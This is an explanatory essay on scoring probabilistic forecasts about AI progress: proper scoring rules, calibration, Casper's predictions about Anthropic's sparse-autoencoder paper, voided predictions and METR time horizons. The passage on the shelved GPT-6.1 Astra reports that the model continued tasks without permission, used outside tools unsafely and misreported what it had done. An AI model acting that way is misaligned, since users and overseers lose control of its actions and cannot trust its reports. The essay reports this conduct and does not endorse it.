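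Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that ratios between probabilities matter more here than distances, and that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. In his example, an event happens one time in ten. One forecaster always says 0 and another always says 25%. The first has the better expected Brier score, even though the event he calls impossible keeps happening. Under the log score, he gets minus infinity the first time it happens. Jewson admits that his case rests on intuition. A supporter of the Brier score could reply that 0 is closer to 10% than 25% is, and that distance matters more for some decisions.

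*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) summarises more formal arguments on both sides. The log score fits the standard method of updating trust in rival experts, in which each expert gains credit in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened. The economist Reinhard Selten wanted the expected loss from misstating a probability to stay the same if the stated and true probabilities swap places, and the Brier score has that symmetry. Under the log score, saying 1% when the truth is 5% adds 0.041 to the expected loss, while saying 5% when the truth is 1% adds only 0.025. Whether that asymmetry is a defect depends on what the forecast is for. Someone preparing for a dangerous AI capability probably wants false reassurance to be penalised more heavily than a false alarm. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021)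 suggests that the Brier score may suit cases in which overconfidence is less dangerous.

Metaculus chose the log score because it wants good forecasts of unlikely but consequential events. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) also favours the log score for rare events with a large impact, such as drought in the UK.

The main practical objection to the logarithmic score is that one bad miss can outweigh the rest of a forecaster's record. Anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens has an average score of minus infinity from then on. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Forecasters whose belief lies within that range still get their best expected score by stating it.

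Another fix, which the Brier score doesn't need, is to accept any forecast but put a floor under the probability when calculating the score. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that with a floor of 0.1% the score is no longer proper. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.2% expects a score of −0.0144 if she reports 0.2% and −0.0138 if she reports 0%. Reporting 0% gives her a better expected score because the floor limits her loss if the event happens, and she scores slightly higher if it doesn't.

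The choice between the log score and the Brier score often makes little difference to a ranking. Bickel studied exams in which 1,030 Stanford students gave probabilities to four possible answers for each of 15 questions. The log score and a rescaled Brier score ranked the students almost identically, with a correlation of 0.991. But exam answers are rarely long shots, so this result is weak evidence about milestones that forecasters put at 1%. The log score is better for a large set of such milestones. The Brier score is safer for one person's ten or twelve predictions because a single surprise can't decide the whole result.

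### Scores relative to a reference

An average Brier score of 0.15 means little without something to compare it with. One possible reference is a person who always says 50% and scores 0.25. Metaculus builds this reference into its Baseline score, which for a yes-or-no question is

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

where p is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer would score 100. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No. Someone who believes 80% therefore expects 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = +28. Claiming 90% would lower that to +21, and claiming 99% would lower it to −34. The Baseline score is a rescaled log score, so it stays proper.

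Always saying 50% is easy to beat when most of the answers are No. Brier used a stricter reference, a forecaster who knows only how often the event happens. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21 in the modern form, and the actual forecasts scored about 0.095. For AI milestones, the right frequency is hard to find in advance. Past papers from lab L might supply one for "beats the baseline", but a first-of-its-kind result has no obvious frequency.

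The Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. Suppose three people give L's paper 80%, 50% and 20%, and it beats the baseline.

| Forecast | Log score | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.22 | +68 | +93 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 | +22 |
| 20% | −1.61 | −132 | −115 |

The Peer scores on a single question always sum to zero, because each person's lead over another is the other's deficit. On the site, both scores are averages over the time a question is open, with a special rule for questions that resolve early. Both also have versions for dates and levels.

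The difference between Baseline and Peer scores matters most when people answer different questions. Suppose Ana forecasts a 95% chance that a large lab will release a new model this year. Everyone else says 97%, and it happens. Ben forecasts a contested benchmark result at 60% when everyone else says 40%, and the result happens. Ana's Baseline score is +93 and Ben's is +26, although Ana did worse than everyone else on her question. Ana's Peer score is −2 and Ben's is +41.

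A Baseline score therefore allows a comparison with chance, and a fair comparison between people who answered the same questions. Comparing Ana's score with Ben's isn't fair, because Ana may have picked an easier question. Raw Brier scores have the same problem. MacKay concludes that scores from tournaments with different sets of events can't be compared fairly, even after dividing them by a reference score.

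Peer scores largely correct for difficulty, so they allow a rough comparison between Ana and Ben. But they depend on who else is forecasting. Beating five newcomers earns the same score as beating five specialists by the same margin. Peer scores also can't show whether anyone was good in absolute terms, since a group of poor forecasters still averages zero. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used a similar correction for Brier scores, subtracting the average on each question and dividing by the spread. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) considers making everyone answer every question, or using the community's median forecast for any question a forecaster skips.

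The way a site combines scores also creates incentives. Metaculus ranks people by the sum of their Baseline scores, which rewards answering many questions. It also ranks them by an average of their Peer scores, which rewards choosing questions carefully. Its staff acknowledge that a user who always copied the community's forecast would do well in the Baseline ranking.

### Calibration

To check a forecaster's calibration, a scorer groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares each group's probability with the share of its forecasts that came true. The two should roughly match in every group.

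Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. The other forecasts 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0, and the second's is 0.25.

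The average Brier score splits into three parts that separate these qualities. Put the forecasts into groups, each with a single stated probability. Let f be the share of all predictions that came true, fₖ the share in group k, qₖ the probability stated for that group and wₖ the fraction of forecasts in it. Then

Brier score = f(1 − f) − Σ wₖ(fₖ − f)² + Σ wₖ(qₖ − fₖ)²

The first part is the score a forecaster would get by predicting the overall frequency every time. The second is the improvement from separating likely milestones from unlikely ones, and the third is the penalty for poor calibration.

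Suppose 10 of 20 milestones happen. A forecaster puts ten in a "likely" group, where eight happen, and ten in an "unlikely" group, where two happen. If she gave the groups probabilities of 80% and 20%, her score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16. If she gave them 95% and 5%, poor calibration adds 0.0225, for a score of 0.1825. That is still much better than the 0.25 she would get, with perfect calibration, by giving every milestone 50%. A reader who knows her record can also easily correct her overconfidence by treating her 95% as 80%, whereas a constant 50% gives the reader no information about which milestones are more likely.

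A calibrated forecaster may also get a mediocre score because the questions are hard. If she is right to say 40%, her expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and she can't honestly lower it without learning something new.

### What a dozen resolved predictions can tell

Suppose a forecaster gives each of twelve milestones a 90% chance and ten of them happen, close to the eleven or so expected if she is well calibrated. The chance of exactly ten is 23% if her 90% claims come true 90% of the time. It is also 23% if they come true only 75% of the time, which would make her badly overconfident, so the result gives no reason to favour either description.

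Scores are just as noisy. Suppose a forecaster has a 70% chance of picking the right side of each yes-or-no question, and she reports that probability. Over twelve questions, she needs at least eight right to get a better Brier score than someone who always says 50%, and she has a 28% chance of falling short. Over a hundred questions, her chance of scoring worse than that person is only about 1%.

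Two competent forecasters are much harder to tell apart. If twelve milestones each have a true chance of 50%, a forecaster who says 60% for all of them has a 39% chance of beating one who says 50%, because the first forecaster wins if seven or more happen. MacKay calculates that a forecaster who is off by ten points in this way has a 16% chance of beating one who gives the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

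MacKay also gives a rule for real forecasts, where nobody knows the true probabilities. If two people's forecasts typically differ by an amount d, the difference between their average Brier scores over N independent questions has a standard deviation of at most d/√N. For forecasts that differ by 0.1, two standard deviations is at most 0.02 over 100 questions and 0.058 over twelve. The perfect forecaster's expected advantage in the previous example is 0.01. MacKay won his first tournament, which covered 64 World Cup matches, by 0.002, and says he probably got lucky.

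Chance can affect a Brier score a lot, even over 64 questions. The Metaculus community scored 0.207 on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. Metaculus staff simulated the outcomes many times, assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the simulated score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* used another simulation to compare a perfect forecaster with one who made random errors. In one case with 100 questions, a statistical test detected the difference less than half the time.

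Luck matters even more if people look only at the top of a ranking. If 200 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. When Metaculus first tried ranking users by average Peer score, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions. It now adds imaginary questions with a score of zero until a user has forty. A user who averages +20 over twelve questions is therefore ranked as if the average were +6.

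These calculations all assume that the questions are independent, but AI milestones often aren't. Stephen Casper's ten predictions about Anthropic's paper on sparse autoencoders all concerned one piece of work, so an unusually strong paper would have made several of them come true together. Ten predictions about papers from ten different labs would be a better test of a forecaster's skill, although a general speed-up in AI research could still affect many of them in the same way.

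## Predictions tied to a named event

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper posted ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a larger model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a pool that may contain millions. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so that they can see what the model is representing and change its behaviour by turning features up or down.

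*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) appeared on 21 May. It describes three autoencoders trained on the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest had about 34 million features. Casper, posting as scasper, judged his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024).

### Ten predictions about one paper

| | What the paper would contain | Probability | Casper's verdict | Brier score |
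|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People look at the inputs that activate a feature and find them coherent | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| 2 | The team turns hand-picked features up or down to test what they do | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| 4 | Fine-tuning through the autoencoder that beats standard low-cost methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
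| 5 | Evidence that a model performs poorly on unfamiliar kinds of input while the autoencoder is active, which could remove unwanted abilities | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| 7 | Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| 8 | Using the autoencoder to detect abnormal inputs without having seen examples | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
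| 9 | Training the model to behave well while something disturbs its features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| 10 | Making arbitrary edits to the model, not ones chosen because a feature suggested them | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

According to the full wording reproduced on Manifold, Casper expected the first three because interpretability researchers had already done similar things. He thought the paper was less likely to show that sparse autoencoders could compete with other techniques in practical use.

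Casper's mean Brier score was 0.022 and his mean log score was −0.139, far better than the 0.25 and −0.693 from always saying 50%. If his probabilities were right, he should have expected a Brier score of 0.104, the average of p(1 − p) over the ten items. His actual score was less than a quarter of that, and the best possible with those probabilities, because everything he considered likely happened and nothing he considered unlikely did.

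He may have been lucky. If the items were independent and his probabilities were correct, there was a 25% chance that all ten would turn out the way he thought more likely.

Casper may also have been underconfident. The probabilities he gave the last seven items add up to 1, so he expected one of them to happen on average, and none did. The chance of none happening was 33% if his probabilities were right and 59% if the true probabilities were half as large. The result therefore favours the halved probabilities, but by less than two to one, which gives a reader who trusted Casper's numbers little reason to stop.

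In hindsight, a much cruder forecast that gave 90% to each of the three things researchers had done before and 10% to each of the others would have scored better, at 0.010. Casper had already divided the list this way, and his finer distinctions among the last seven items couldn't improve his score once all seven failed.

However, the items were probably not independent. Templeton and colleagues wrote the paper to find out whether a method that had worked on a tiny model would also work on a large one. If Anthropic had instead set out to compare sparse autoencoders with rival techniques, several of the last seven items would have been more likely. A single correct guess about the paper's subject might explain all seven No verdicts.

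In the extreme case, one hidden quantity, such as how ambitious the paper was, determines the outcome of all ten items. Suppose this quantity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100, and an item happens if the value is below its stated percentage. The first three items then all happen if the value is below 80, and the last seven all fail if it is 25 or more. Casper's pattern would occur 55% of the time, compared with 25% under independence. The expected Brier score is 0.104 in both cases, but dependence makes very good and very bad scores more likely.

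### Whether the steering experiments count

Casper judged his own forecast, and not all of his verdicts were obvious. In the comments, Zack_M_Davis asked about the paper's steering experiments, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by turning features up or down. Davis wanted to know whether Casper thought steering wasn't a practical task, or thought the paper had failed to show that it was competitive. As Davis understood it, the case for this kind of steering was that it could avoid some failures of training a model on human feedback.

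Casper replied that the experiments were good and were the reason he had counted item 3, but that they didn't satisfy items 6 or 10. This was because the team had not fixed a list of edits in advance, so it could choose edits that its features happened to make easy, and because it had not compared its edits with those from other methods. He conceded that a fair comparison would be hard, because an autoencoder needs a lot of computation before anyone can make the first edit. Another commenter, Aaron_Scher, also criticised the lack of comparisons, apart from a brief one in the appendix, and said the team could have tested whether changing features related to flattery affected scores on a flattery benchmark.

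Casper's verdict is reasonable, but his wording allowed others. The main claim of item 4 requires the method to beat a baseline. The main claim of item 6 is only "finding and manually fixing" a harmful behaviour, and the requirement to compete with another method comes later, in a comment about what would make the result useful. Casper added "competitively" to the claim when he announced the verdict. Someone who had read only the main claim might have counted a successful edit without any comparison. A strict judge could also have rejected item 3, because Casper's explanation of it mentions diagnosis and debugging, and steering a model is arguably neither.

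| Ruling | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|
| Casper's verdict | 0.022 | −0.139 |
| Item 3 not met | 0.082 | −0.278 |
| Item 6 also met | 0.072 | −0.249 |
| Item 10 also met | 0.112 | −0.433 |

Changing the verdict on item 3 makes the Brier score almost four times worse, though still slightly better than the 0.104 Casper should have expected. If a judge had counted the steering experiments towards item 10, which Casper had given only 5%, his score would have been slightly worse than expected. With so few items, one disputed ruling affects the score more than most differences in skill would. A judge other than Casper would have been better, especially as the same post accused Anthropic of overselling its research.

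### A score for the paper

Casper also gave the paper a score of −0.74, which is not a score of his own forecasts. The paper gained 1 − p points for each thing it did and lost p points for each thing it didn't do, where p was the probability he had stated. It gained 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20 points for the first three items and lost a total of 1.00 for the other seven.

The sum is simpler than it looks. Each item contributes its outcome (1 or 0) minus its probability, so the total is the number of items achieved minus the number expected:

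3 − 3.74 = −0.74

The figure shows how the paper compared with Casper's expectations. It supports his complaint that the paper "underperformed", which is compatible with his praise for its experiments. A commenter, sanxiyn, compared this to a share price falling when a profitable company earns less than investors expected.

The formula can't grade the forecaster. Someone who gave all ten items a 30% chance would have expected three of them to happen, so the paper would get a 0, which looks perfect. Yet the forecast's Brier score would be 0.21, more than nine times worse than Casper's. Forecasters could also exploit the formula easily. If higher scores were better, anyone could get +3 by giving every item 0%, and if the aim was to be close to zero, a forecaster would only need to get the total right.

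Even as a grade for the paper, −0.74 is weak evidence. If Casper's probabilities were right and the items were independent, the number achieved would typically differ from the expected number by about 1, its standard deviation, so a shortfall of 0.74 is ordinary. If the items tend to succeed or fail together, larger shortfalls would be ordinary too. The stronger part of his criticism is that the paper had not shown that sparse autoencoders were better than existing tools at a practical task, which is true regardless of the total.

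### What an event-based prediction gains

Casper tied his predictions to Anthropic's paper, so he didn't have to guess when it would be published. An outside researcher can know a lot about which experiments are promising without knowing how long the lab will take to write them up. If Casper had set a deadline of 20 May, all ten predictions would have resolved No, including the one he had put at 99%, because the paper came out on 21 May.

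Casper also had his answer after only sixteen days, and could compare his expectations with a document that many people were reading at the time. Traders in the later Manifold market based on his list waited until June 2025. Ruby, who selected Casper's post for promotion on the forum LessWrong, thought that predicting research results could help people learn which research to prioritise. This learning is easier if the result arrives while forecasters still remember their reasons.

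Writing the predictions down beforehand also made Casper's criticism more credible. A critic can easily say after reading any paper that it should have included more comparisons. Casper had already listed specific experiments, with probabilities, so readers could check that he hadn't raised his standards after seeing the results.

### Which publication is the next one

"Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders" is ambiguous because Anthropic also publishes informal research notes. Templeton and colleagues cite one from April 2024 for details of how they trained their autoencoders. If Casper had made his predictions at the start of April, a literal reader might have judged them against that note, which probably would not have met most of them.

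The notes continued after the paper. Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* opens with an essay by Chris Olah on the obstacles ahead for the field. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results in the series like a colleague's preliminary thoughts at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. This is a good reason to exclude the notes, but a forecaster has to state the exclusion beforehand.

A note from two years later would be harder to classify. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new sparse autoencoder that works on the average of a whole conversation turn instead of on each token. People in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed it, and the note links to a full paper. Someone who had predicted in May 2026 that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would beat a standard baseline would have needed to know whether the note or the linked paper counted as that paper,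 and whether work by fellows counted as Anthropic's.

The result was mixed. A language model acting as judge picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using the new features, but 95% of the time using the standard ones. When asked which features described the turn more completely, it chose the new ones 77% of the time. The prediction could therefore be scored as right or wrong depending on the measure, even after everyone agreed on the publication.

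Labs also choose how to divide their work among papers. If Anthropic had published its inspection of features first and saved the steering experiments for a second paper, only item 1 would have happened, and Casper's Brier score would have been 0.172 instead of 0.022 for the same research. A forecast about the next paper is partly a forecast of how much the authors will put in it. One commenter, Chris_Leong, was content for Anthropic to first show that the method worked on a large model, but said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if a year passed without significant progress on the other tests.

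Better wording would solve part of this problem. Casper could have written "the first full paper on sparse autoencoders that Anthropic publishes after 5 May 2024, not counting its *Circuits Updates*". He could also have counted papers released within a month of each other as one, which would have reduced the effect of splitting the results. Under any wording, the outcome would still depend partly on which results the authors chose to publish together.

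### Work that is already finished

The paper came out only sixteen days after the predictions, and Anthropic had described its training method in April. Most of the experiments had probably been finished when Casper wrote his list, so he was predicting what a nearly complete paper would report rather than what researchers would go on to discover.

Scoring such a forecast is valid because Casper did not know the answer, and a proper scoring rule works just as well for an unknown fact about the past. But a good score is mostly evidence that he understood Anthropic's research habits. It is much weaker evidence that he could predict how quickly interpretability would improve, because the field had hardly any time to improve.

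It also makes it harder to compare forecasters fairly. An Anthropic employee who had read a draft could have given nearly every item 0% or 100% and beaten Casper easily. Outsiders who forecast after a conference talk or a leaked abstract also have an advantage over those who forecast before it. Forecasters should record the date and whether they have seen any unpublished results, and comparisons should only include people with roughly the same information.

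One way to test foresight would be to make a prediction about the first paper whose experiments begin after the forecast, but outsiders usually can't tell when a paper's experiments began. Predictions about the next generation of a model, or about a contest whose problems nobody has written yet, come closer to testing foresight.

### Authors who can read the forecast

Anthropic's researchers could have read Casper's predictions while there was still time to change the paper. He says members of the interpretability team knew about his criticism that they didn't test their methods against alternatives. They might have managed one extra comparison in the two weeks left, though there is no sign that his post led them to add one.

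Authors have more control over the outcomes of some predictions than others. They could satisfy item 1 just by showing readers some examples. For item 4, they could choose to compare their method with standard fine-tuning methods, but they couldn't choose whether it would win. They could still leave out the comparison if their method lost, so they have more influence over whether a paper reports a success than over whether the method works.

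When a forecast influences the outcome, a proper scoring rule can stop rewarding honesty. Suppose a lab tends to do what people publicly expect of it. The chance that its paper includes some experiment is 20% if a prominent forecaster says 0%, 80% if she says 100%, and rises linearly in between. Only a forecast of 50% matches the chance it creates, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. Forecasting either 0% or 100% gives her a better (lower) expected score of 0.20, even though she knows the forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points.

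The usual proof that a scoring rule is proper doesn't apply if the forecast changes the outcome, because it assumes that the probability of the outcome is the same whatever the forecaster says. The same problem arises in a market if an author can buy shares in "Yes" and then add the experiment.

Forecasters can avoid influencing the researchers by keeping their predictions secret until the paper appears. To prove that they haven't altered the text, they can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that would almost certainly change if anyone changed a word. Secrecy also removes the public pressure on the researchers, which a critic may want to keep. Casper wanted Anthropic to start beating baselines. If his low probabilities had provoked the team into doing so, the paper would have improved even though his score got worse.

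### An event that never came

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported OpenAI's confirmation on 28 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done.

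Suppose someone had assigned a 60% probability in mid-September to the prediction "When OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Astra, ARC Prize will report a score of at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness." OpenAI did not release the model, so there was nothing to judge and the prediction should be void. Counting it as No would penalise the forecaster for a safety decision that had nothing to do with the score.

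The right time to void the prediction is less obvious. Mint called the decision a pause in its headline. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would keep refining the underlying model, which might contribute to later versions of GPT-6. A cautious judge could have waited in case the model came out late under its original name.

OpenAI did not release the earlier update. In November it released a different version, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the earlier update as scrapped. By then a judge could safely void the prediction. If the prediction had included "void if OpenAI has not released it by 31 December 2026", nobody would have had to interpret the company's intentions.

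Small differences in the name of the event would have led to different treatment.

| Event named in September 2026 | What happened by mid-November | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI dropped it | Void |
| Release of GPT-6.1 | GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra came out, but no Astra version | Open to dispute |
| Release of OpenAI's next Astra model | GPT-6.2 Astra came out | Scored |

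The middle wording is the most dangerous because a judge could confidently score the wrong model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra costs half as much as Sol and that OpenAI still recommends Sol or the older GPT-6 Astra for the most complex coding. If a forecaster predicted that "GPT-6.1" would beat GPT-6 Astra at difficult coding, and meant the flagship, a judge who applied the prediction to Terra would probably score it No.

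A forecast about "OpenAI's next Astra model" can still be scored after the cancellation, but the score will be for a model that appeared later, after OpenAI had worked on stronger safeguards. That's reasonable if the forecast is about the company's progress in general, but voiding is better if it's about something specific to GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Why voiding can preserve honesty

A prediction that is void unless its event happens asks for a conditional probability: how likely is the result, if the event takes place? Voiding doesn't stop a proper score from rewarding the honest answer. Let c be the probability that the event happens, and p the probability of Yes if it does. A forecaster who states q can expect this event to add

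c × [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] + (1 − c) × 0

to the sum of her Brier scores. The first part covers the case in which the event happens, and the second is zero because a void prediction adds nothing. Whatever the value of c, as long as it isn't zero, she does best by stating q = p. Averaging over scored predictions instead of adding them up doesn't change this, since her choice of q matters only if the event happens.

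If a cancelled release voids the question, a forecaster doesn't need to estimate how likely the release is. If she thinks there's a 70% chance of a release and a 60% chance of a score above the threshold given a release, she should forecast 60%. If the rules instead counted a cancelled release as No, she should forecast 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Forecasters have to know which rule applies, because the same beliefs lead to different forecasts under each.

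The proof fails if the forecast affects c. Suppose a respected forecaster predicts whether a model will cause a serious security incident in its first month, and the prediction is void if the company never releases it. She believes the chance is 50%. If she says so, the company releases the model and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she says 80%, the company becomes nervous and the chance of release falls to 20%. Her expected score is 0.34 if the model is released, but the prediction adds only 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.068 to her expected total. Exaggerating the danger helps her because it makes the prediction more likely to be void.

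It also fails if the judge's decision to void a prediction depends on the forecast or on how the result looks. A forecaster who judges her own predictions may honestly find that the criteria were unclear, but notice this only after a miss. Suppose she gives ten predictions 80% each, and eight come true. Her Brier score is 0.16. If she voids one of the two misses, her score improves to 0.107, and 89% of her scored predictions have come true. Rules written in advance and an independent judge protect against this.

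### How voids affect a track record

Even an honest rule for voiding predictions can leave a misleading record, because cancelled events are rarely a random sample. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model had become worse at staying within the limits users set. A prediction that it would be better at this than its predecessor, to be judged on release, would have become void partly because of the same problem that would have made it false. A forecaster who had given it 90% would have avoided a bad score, and one who had given it 10% would have received no credit.

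To see how large the effect could be, suppose half of a lab's new models are better behaved than the ones before, and the lab releases all of these but only 40% of the others. Out of 100 models, it releases 50 better ones and 20 of the others, so 71% of released models are an improvement. The right conditional forecast is 71%, and a forecaster who gives it every time will be perfectly calibrated on the predictions that get scored. But a reader who takes this to mean that 71% of the lab's training runs produce better-behaved models will overestimate the true share, which is 50%.

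The conditional forecast may still be exactly what a customer needs if they will only ever use released models. Someone studying whether training methods are improving needs a different trigger, such as "when OpenAI either releases the model or announces that it will not". With that trigger, OpenAI's public explanation might have been enough to resolve the prediction about staying within limits.

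Predictions whose events have not yet happened can distort a record in a similar way. Suppose ten labs are each working on a paper, and five will report success within six months while the other five will report failure after two years. One forecaster gave every paper a 50% chance of success, and another gave each 90%. After a year, only the successes have been published, so the first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has 0.01. Once all ten papers are published, the first still has 0.25 but the second has 0.41.

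Voiding predictions that are still pending at a cut-off date would not fix this. A one-year cut-off would remove all five failures and make the early, misleading score permanent. A track record of event-based predictions should therefore list void and pending predictions next to the scored ones, with their stated probabilities and the reason for each void. Readers can then see whether the unscored predictions are mostly ones that were likely to go wrong.

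## Predictions tied to a calendar date

Setting a deadline prevents most cases in which a prediction would have to be voided. Suppose the September 2026 prediction about GPT-6.1 Astra had instead read, "By 31 December 2026, ARC Prize will report a score of at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness for some OpenAI model." OpenAI's decision to drop one release might have made that result less likely, but a judge could still have scored the prediction at the end of the year.

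A date-based prediction may claim that something will have happened by a certain date, or it may predict the best published score on that date. Both kinds concern the public record, which may lag well behind what AI systems can do by then.

### From a capability to a published result

For the ARC-AGI-3 prediction to come true, a good enough model has to exist, somebody has to test it with the right harness, and the result has to come out by 31 December. Suppose a forecaster gives the first a 60% chance. If the model exists, she gives it a 70% chance of being tested in time, and if it is tested, she gives the result an 80% chance of appearing by the deadline. Her forecast should be

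0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 34%

Someone who thought only about the technology would put the chance of a Yes at 60%, but it is 34%. The chance of a No is 66%, and 26 of those 66 points are cases where the model existed but no result appeared in time. Anyone who took a No as proof that AI had not got that far would therefore be wrong about two times in five.

Unpublished capabilities are common at large AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any public one. None of those scores would have counted toward a forecast of the best published score.

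The best published score also depends on how many models people test. They may miss the strongest model if they test only a few, and the record can be too high if they test many, because the top result often benefited from luck. For example, if five models all have a true score of 3 and measurements have a standard deviation of 20%, the highest of the five results will be about 3.7 on average.

### The longest time horizon by the end of 2026

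In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public, to predict the longest 80% time horizon any AI model would achieve by the end of the year. METR measures these horizons, so the answer depends on which models it tests and when it publishes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates the 80% time horizon, a measure of task difficulty. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. That chance falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is the task length at which it drops to 80%. A three-hour horizon refers to the time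 a person needs, and the model usually finishes much faster.

The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply the curve falls. If b is 1, the chance of success is 80% when t is a quarter of h, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours. The two figures can't be substituted for each other, and a forecast has to say which one it means.

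The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts'.

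The panel may still have underestimated the final figure, but the timing of this news makes that seem more likely than it is. The longest horizon measured so far can rise at any time but can fall only if METR revises its estimates. A forecast can therefore look too low in May, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year ends.

In January, Cotra forecast the 50% horizon for the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record was then about five hours, but by late February METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts had been much too conservative. This is reasonable, since the horizon would have to almost stop growing to end the year near 15 hours. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from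 5.3 to 66 hours, so the increase from five hours was very uncertain.

By late November, the latest 80% figure in common use was still the one for Mythos Preview, but people disagreed about its size. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, read METR's chart as showing about 4 hours. That reading would put the year's record above all three medians, while the Forecasting Research Institute's figure puts it above only the public's. The chart's logarithmic scale makes it easy to misread a value by the difference between these two figures, so a judge should use METR's published number.

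Naam also discusses extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, they give a task length of nearly 9 hours, 33 times the 16 minutes that Naam estimates, after adjustments, for models working inside OpenAI. Naam thinks such figures badly overstate what AI can do in real work. The extrapolations are not METR measurements, so they can't settle a question about the longest horizon METR has published.

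### Results that come late or not at all

METR takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and often longer. It publishes its estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the result. It warns readers not to treat its list of time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. In August 2026, the list still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

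The delay between a model's release and the publication of its results can push a result past the end of a year. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, but METR published the models' time horizons on 3 and 4 February 2026. A question about the longest horizon published by 31 December 2025 would have left out both models, though anyone could already use them.

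A question writer can allow for the delay between release and measurement by setting a separate, later deadline for the measurement. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* counts any model released by 31 August but closes two months later. Even that may be too short, because the result for Gemini 3 Pro came 11 weeks after its release, and the same delay for a model released on 31 August would put its result in mid-November. For the end of 2026, a safer wording would be "the longest 80% horizon that METR publishes by 31 March 2027 for a model released by 31 December 2026". This wording delays the answer by three months, and it doesn't help with models METR never tests.

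Some forecasters take the evaluator's decisions into account. Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* resolves Yes if METR estimates an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026. Traders gave it 86% in April, but one leaned towards betting that the question would never get a proper answer, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough for new models and might not continue. Three weeks later, Mythos Preview passed the threshold by six minutes.

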